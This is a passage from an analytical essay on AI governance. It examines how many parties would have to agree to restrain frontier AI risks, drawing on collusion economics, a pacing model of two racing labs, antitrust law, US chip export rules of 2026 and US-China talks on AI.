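| White House Accord | Moonshot, if attackers use its open weights | Nvidia, so long as its own models trail the frontier |
| Anthropic's June framework | A lab that spends $900 million on research and loses control of its model | An office-software company with $600 million in AI revenue and an ordinary chatbot |

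The European Commission could reduce some of these errors by designating a small but capable general-purpose model under Annex XIII. The Commission would have to learn about the model first, and a specialised design tool might not count as general-purpose. Someone who steals a model's weights is harder to cover, because every test based on training or spending applies to developers. A law can reach thieves only indirectly, by requiring developers to protect their weights.

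Covering a harmless company does less damage than missing a dangerous one. Suppose a wider test covered 50 harmless companies and cost each of them $1 million a year in paperwork. If a catastrophe would do $10 trillion of damage, the $50 million a year would be worth spending if the wider test reduced the yearly chance of catastrophe by at least 1 in 200,000. This favours a broad first tier with light duties, like California's, and heavier duties for fewer developers. It doesn't justify covering companies without limit, since a regulator with ten inspectors and sixty companies to watch would have less time for the few that could cause a disaster.

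## How many parties would have to agree

A law binds a company whether or not it consents, but no legislature has authority over both Anthropic and Moonshot. A limit on both has to come from an agreement between the companies or their governments, or from someone who controls something both companies need.

### Why larger groups find it harder

Suppose $n$ firms sell the same product, which costs nothing to make and sells for 100 minus the total quantity. Together they earn the most by selling 50 units in all and sharing the proceeds equally. A firm that secretly sells more lowers the price for everyone but keeps all of its extra sales. If it picks the best quantity for itself, it multiplies its own profit by

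$$m=\frac{(n+1)^2}{4n},$$

which is about 1.13 for two firms and 1.56 for four. The temptation grows with the group because more of the damage falls on others.

It also matters how long the cheating goes unnoticed. Suppose the other firms find out after $k$ months and then compete normally for ever, which leaves each firm with $1/m$ of its profit under the deal. A firm that values each month's profit at 95 percent of the previous month's does better by keeping the deal if

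$$0.95^k \ge \frac{m}{m+1}.$$

The table shows this for two parties (such as the United States and China), for the four developers within three months of the leader in April 2026, for the seven within nine months, and for twenty, the effective number in Akimitsu's count of releases.

| Parties | Gain from cheating (percent of a month's profit) | Longest delay in detection that still deters it (months) | Chance that all the others comply (percent) | Pairs of parties |
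|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13 | 12 | 90 | 1 |
| 4 | 56 | 9 | 73 | 6 |
| 7 | 129 | 7 | 53 | 21 |
| 20 | 451 | 3 | 14 | 190 |

The fourth column assumes that each party has a 90 percent chance of complying, independently of the others. Martinez Martinez and Normann, who ran experiments on cooperation in prisoner's dilemmas, distinguish uncertainty about what others will do from the temptation to defect. Adding players can mean that cooperation no longer serves each player's interest, or it can make players too unsure of one another to cooperate even when it does.

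The last column is a rough guide to how much effort bargaining would take. A chair who talks to each party separately can replace 190 conversations with 20. But if the deal needs every signature, each party can still hold out for better terms.

### Olson on small groups

Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) argues that whether a group provides a shared good depends on how the benefits are divided as well as on the number of members. In a "privileged" group, at least one member gains enough from the good to justify providing it alone. In an "intermediate" group, no member does, but the group is small enough for members to notice who contributes. In a "latent" group, nobody notices who contributes, so members do so only to earn a separate reward or avoid a penalty.

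Suppose a safety measure costs $20 billion and is worth $100 billion to five labs, divided in proportion to the compute they use. OpenAI would gain $28 billion and DeepMind $26 billion, so either would pay for the measure alone. Anthropic would gain $19 billion, so it would wait for someone else to pay. If the same benefit were split equally among twenty labs, each would gain $5 billion and none would pay alone. In this example, a higher HHI makes it more likely that some lab will pay for the measure.

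Even a single developer, which needs no one else's agreement, can do too little to prevent a catastrophe, because most of the benefit goes to people who own no part of any lab. Suppose a monopoly developer worth $1 trillion could remove a 1 percent chance of a catastrophe costing the world $10 trillion. Removing that risk is worth $100 billion to the world, but on financial grounds the developer would spend at most $10 billion, or 1 percent of its own value.

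### What happens in experimental markets

Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2001), in *Two are Few and Four are Many*, reviewed earlier experiments and ran new ones with two, three, four and five firms under the same conditions. Each participant decided how much to produce. In the invented market above, a perfect cartel would sell 50 units. If each firm chose its best quantity given what the others sold, the total would be 67 units with two firms, 75 with three, 80 with four and 83 with five. A total below the figure for that number of firms is a sign of collusion.

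There was some collusion in the two-firm markets, and firms in the three-firm markets tended to produce at the self-interested level. Firms in the markets with four or five firms never colluded, and typically produced at that level or above it.

Later studies broadly support this. *Number Effects and Tacit Collusion in Experimental Oligopolies* (Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr, 2018) combined the published experiments with two new ones, which had 368 participants, and found that collusion fell as the number of firms rose from two to three, and again from three to four. More time doesn't seem to help larger groups collude. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth ran markets for 1,200 periods. Their two-firm markets slowly became collusive, as in an earlier study, but none of their four-firm markets did so permanently.

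The evidence that adding a third firm reduces collusion is weaker for experienced managers. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* cites a 2014 study by Waichman and colleagues, who found more collusion with two firms than with three when players couldn't communicate. Among participants who were managers, the difference wasn't statistically significant.

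Communication affects collusion more than an extra firm does. Fonseca and Normann (2012), in *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion*, had participants set prices instead of quantities, with and without the chance to talk. Talking raised profits in groups of every size, and medium-sized groups gained the most.

These results support the idea that cooperation gets harder as a group grows, but there is little reason to think that four is also the limit for AI labs. A lab that goes too fast could destroy itself along with its rivals, which gives it a reason for restraint that the sellers in these experiments didn't have. But a participant who lost money in one round could recover in the next, whereas a lab that falls behind may never catch up. The experimental markets also had no new entrants, while a pact among today's leading labs could give an outside lab time to overtake them.

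### When two firms can hold back

Fudenberg and Koh model the shared danger with two firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Each firm can develop AI at any speed from zero to full and change speed at any moment. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed fraction $g$ of full speed. A disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible only if the more capable firm goes beyond what safety knowledge can handle. Pacing means both firms advance at the same speed as safety knowledge.

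A firm's profits grow at a rate $\alpha$ when it develops at full speed, and shrink at a smaller rate $\beta$ when its rival does. If both race instead of pacing, the profits of each grow faster by $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$. In the simplest case the yearly hazard is a constant $\lambda$ whenever the leader is beyond the safe level, and three outcomes are possible:

- If $\lambda<(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$, the firms race, because the extra growth is worth more to them than the danger costs.
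- If $\lambda$ is between $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$ and $(1-g)\alpha$, both racing and pacing can last.
- If $\lambda>(1-g)\alpha$, pacing can last and permanent racing can't, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

Suppose $\alpha$ is 60 percent a year, $\beta$ is 40 percent and safety knowledge advances at half speed. The two cutoffs are then hazards of 10 and 30 percent a year. Between them, both firms would be better off if both paced, but each will race if it expects the other to. An agreement could be very valuable in this range even without penalties, because it could change what each firm expects. If safety knowledge advanced at three quarters of full speed, the cutoffs would fall to 5 and 15 percent, so faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain.

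Hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain. In an extension of the model, each firm sees its rival's work only when the rival deploys it, after a fixed lag, so a firm can speed up in secret and build a lead before the other responds. With the same numbers and a discount rate of 25 percent a year, pacing can survive a lag of up to about 4 months if the hazard is 11 percent a year, 8 months if it is 12 percent and 20 months if it is 15 percent. Pacing fails however short the lag if the hazard is below 10 percent, and can survive any lag if it is 30 percent or more.

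This gives labs a selfish reason to let outsiders see their unreleased models. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing evaluators, such as METR staff, inside the company to shorten the time before a rival can respond. An evaluator who had to wait three months for permission to publish would help much less.

The model assumes that both firms know the hazard and agree on it. In the example, a lab that put the hazard at 5 percent a year would want to race, while one that put it at 20 percent would want to pace, and transparency about capabilities would not settle the dispute. The model also has only two firms. With a third lab outside the pact, the frontier could pass the safe level however carefully the other two behaved. Slowing down alone may still help, as in Gan's three-lab scenario, where it achieves about a quarter of what a common rule would.

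### Antitrust limits on a pact between labs

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn most agreements between competitors to limit output without considering their benefits, and a joint promise not to train larger models resembles such an agreement. Sharing the results of dangerous-capability tests or writing a common safety standard carries much less legal risk, because courts usually weigh the benefits of such cooperation against the harm to competition.

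Neither good intentions nor official encouragement is a strong defence in an antitrust case. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had barred its members from competing on price and argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. In 1940 the Court held that the tacit approval of government employees did not give immunity to oil companies that had propped up prices. So Trump's signature on the White House Accord probably wouldn't protect the labs if they used its meetings to agree on a pause.

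If two labs slow down because each can see the other doing so, they have made no agreement, and this is generally lawful. Fudenberg and Koh's firms need only to see each other slowing down. But in the experimental markets, groups of four firms failed to cooperate when they didn't talk. Talking helped them cooperate, and antitrust law is strictest about that kind of conversation.

Congress could remove the antitrust problem by imposing the limit itself or by exempting the labs. The Defense Production Act already gives companies an antitrust defence for some government-approved voluntary agreements. Antitrust law is also of little use against a monopoly further up the supply chain. Akimitsu argues that it can't reach the most concentrated suppliers because they are foreign or state-controlled, so governments turn to export controls and industrial policy.

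### The number of parties for each measure

| What one counts | Parties to an agreement | What others can verify | Who stays outside | Risk it would address |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip suppliers | 1 to 5, depending on the part | Shipments and factory output | Owners of chips already delivered, smugglers, and Huawei | Loss of control and seizure of power, by slowing the growth of compute |
| Compute owners | 5, with 71 percent of the total | Size, location and power use of data centres | Owners of the other 29 percent | Loss of control, by limiting very large training runs |
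| Leading developers | 2 to 7, depending on the lag allowed | Released models, and private ones if evaluators work inside | Followers, and anyone who steals a model | Loss of control |
| States | 2, or 4 with Taiwan and the Netherlands | Large data centres, but little of what runs in them | Other countries that host data centres | Preventive war and seizure of power |
| Holders of open weights | Unknown | Almost nothing | Any holder who ignores the agreement | Misuse |
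| Users | More than a billion | Requests that reach a company's servers | People who run models on their own machines | Misuse and mass persuasion |
| Dependent sectors | A few regulators and shared suppliers per country | Contracts, and tests of fallbacks | Foreign suppliers and unregulated sectors | Simultaneous failure |

Compute is the easiest of these to monitor. Akimitsu cites Sastry and colleagues (2024), who point out that outsiders can detect and count it, suppliers can withhold it from someone, and its supply chain is very concentrated. Published model weights have none of these advantages.

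An agreement can restrain far more people than negotiate it, so the rows for users and open weights do not require every holder to sign. A company that runs its models on its own servers can impose conditions on a billion people by changing its terms of service and closing accounts. An agreement on open weights would have to come before publication, when the parties are the perhaps ten developers able to release a dangerous model.

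An agreement to prevent the gradual loss of human influence would have to include the millions of firms that adopt AI. Governments could slow the process with taxes or labour laws, but each would worry about losing industry to other countries. A limit on compute would also slow it, for as long as AI needs a lot of compute to do the work.

### Binding developers through their suppliers

In November 2026 the US government tried to restrain Chinese developers without their consent. Chinese companies had been renting advanced American chips in other countries' data centres instead of importing them. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau said its new rule would stop companies from getting around existing restrictions this way (BIS, 2026).

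According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips, anywhere in the world, needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, or to their subsidiaries. A data centre that already serves such companies has 90 days from November 19 to get a licence, or it may lose access to future chips. An operator in Malaysia that wants more Nvidia chips therefore has a strong reason to check its customers or turn them away.

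The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 of them. At 30 percent of their rated speed, that many chips could repeat DeepSeek V3's training run in about 85 days. Repeating Grok 4's run in 100 days would take about 130 times as many. Operators can't avoid the limit by spreading a customer's work over several sites, because the rule adds together data centres that share work over a network.

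*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to stretch from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. If each new Moonshot model is two months behind the leader at release, then with a release every six months the lag grows to eight months before the next one and averages five. With a release once a year, it grows to fourteen months and averages eight.

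This expectation comes from unnamed sources, and the US may grant some licences. It is still good evidence that a few suppliers, acting under one government's orders, can slow a developer without its agreement. The suppliers probably wouldn't do this unprompted, because they would lose sales.

Leading developers can also restrain those behind them. The Business Times reports that Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic have safeguards against distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. The chip rule could delay GLM-5.5 until 2027.

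None of this slows the frontier. The rule doesn't limit American labs, and data centres in Asia are already looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. If Moonshot falls further behind, attackers will have to wait longer for a powerful open-weight model, but the leaders' advantage over everyone else will grow. That lowers the risk of misuse and may raise the risk of a seizure of power. Governments could use the same licences to enforce a shared limit by supplying only data centres that admit inspectors and applying the same condition to American labs.

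### How efficiency weakens the suppliers' hold

While its larger model was delayed, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion. A chip restriction had less effect on this model because Z.ai needed fewer chips for the same result.

If the compute needed for a given capability keeps halving every nine months, a model that takes 100,000 H100-equivalents to train today will take 760 in about 5.3 years and fall under the American threshold. The government could lower the threshold, but it would then have to monitor many more data centres, and the chips installed in the meantime would remain in use.

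Fogelson and colleagues see the same problem for regulation in general. If developers with small budgets catch up, controlling a capability may require many actors to comply or hardware to enforce the rules. Hardware enforcement would need new technology and a great deal of political will. An agreement through suppliers can therefore gain several years in which others can prepare defences. It is most useful against dangers that depend on being ahead, because the leaders will still need the largest clusters even after everyone else can match their current capabilities.

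### What the United States and China have agreed

A two-party agreement between governments looks like the easiest in the table. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed on a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes almost identical statements from the two sides, although the American one uses Trump's term, "Super Intelligence". The dialogue was due to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

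On November 20, after Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how this will work. An officer who approved 200 targets an hour would have 18 seconds for each, but would still be involved in every decision. Outsiders also could not verify the promise, because an army can change its software overnight.

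The incident channel may be the most useful of these results. If a lab in one country lost control of a model and it attacked computers in the other, a quick message could keep the other country from mistaking the accident for an act of war. But neither the channel nor the promise about military decisions limits what anyone may train or publish. The chip rule took effect the day before Bessent spoke, so the United States was tightening restrictions on Chinese developers while it negotiated with their government.

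Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to competition between the two countries as well as between firms. If so, secrecy is the main obstacle, because neither government is likely to let the other's inspectors into its best lab. Each government would also have to control its own developers, so an agreement between the two would still require at least seven companies to change what they do.

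### Easier agreement and more powerful parties

Governments might make agreement easier by reducing the number of developers, but each remaining developer would have more power. Two national projects would need only one negotiation, but a leader who took over either project would control that country's best AI and face no domestic rival with a comparable model. The two projects might also agree on something that benefits them and harms everyone else, as cartels do. Someone who worries mainly about a seizure of power could reasonably prefer seven labs, even if they cooperate less than two national projects would.

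In Gan's scenario, two racing labs face a 53 percent chance of catastrophe, and labs under a common rule face 6 percent. If a single merged lab also faced 6 percent, merging the two racing labs would lower the total risk unless it created a more than 50 percent chance that someone would use the merged lab to seize power.

That comparison leaves out an agreement between separate labs. If there were an 80 percent chance that the two labs would keep to a common rule, and they raced otherwise, the chance of catastrophe would be about 15 percent. Merging would then be better only if the chance of a seizure of power were below 10 percent. In Polborn's example where technology is less decisive, two competitors face a risk of 6.7 percent without any agreement, so a merger could be worse even if the chance of a seizure of power were lower than that 10 percent. These inputs are invented, but they show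 that the case for merging depends on agreement being unlikely, and agreement is most likely when there are only two labs.

The best reply to the objection is that an agreement needs few signatories, and this is possible even with many developers. Chip suppliers and a handful of governments could limit the largest training runs while dozens of labs kept competing below the limit, and no lab would gain control of another's models.

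This reply only partly succeeds, because whoever controls the chips gains power too. An office that can deny chips to a reckless lab can also deny them to a lab whose owner criticises the president. The November rule already distinguishes companies by where they are headquartered, and another part, covering exports to five countries including Malaysia and Brazil, largely spares American companies.

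One safeguard is to give the authorities that control chip supplies the power to stop a training run but not to order one. For example, American, Dutch and Taiwanese authorities could each have to approve chips for the largest clusters. Any of them could then block a dangerous project, but they could also block a harmless one or demand a favour for their approval. For a few very large training runs, that risk seems better than leaving one government to decide alone. Applying the rule to the whole chip trade would be a bad idea, because thousands of ordinary customers would have to wait for three approvals.
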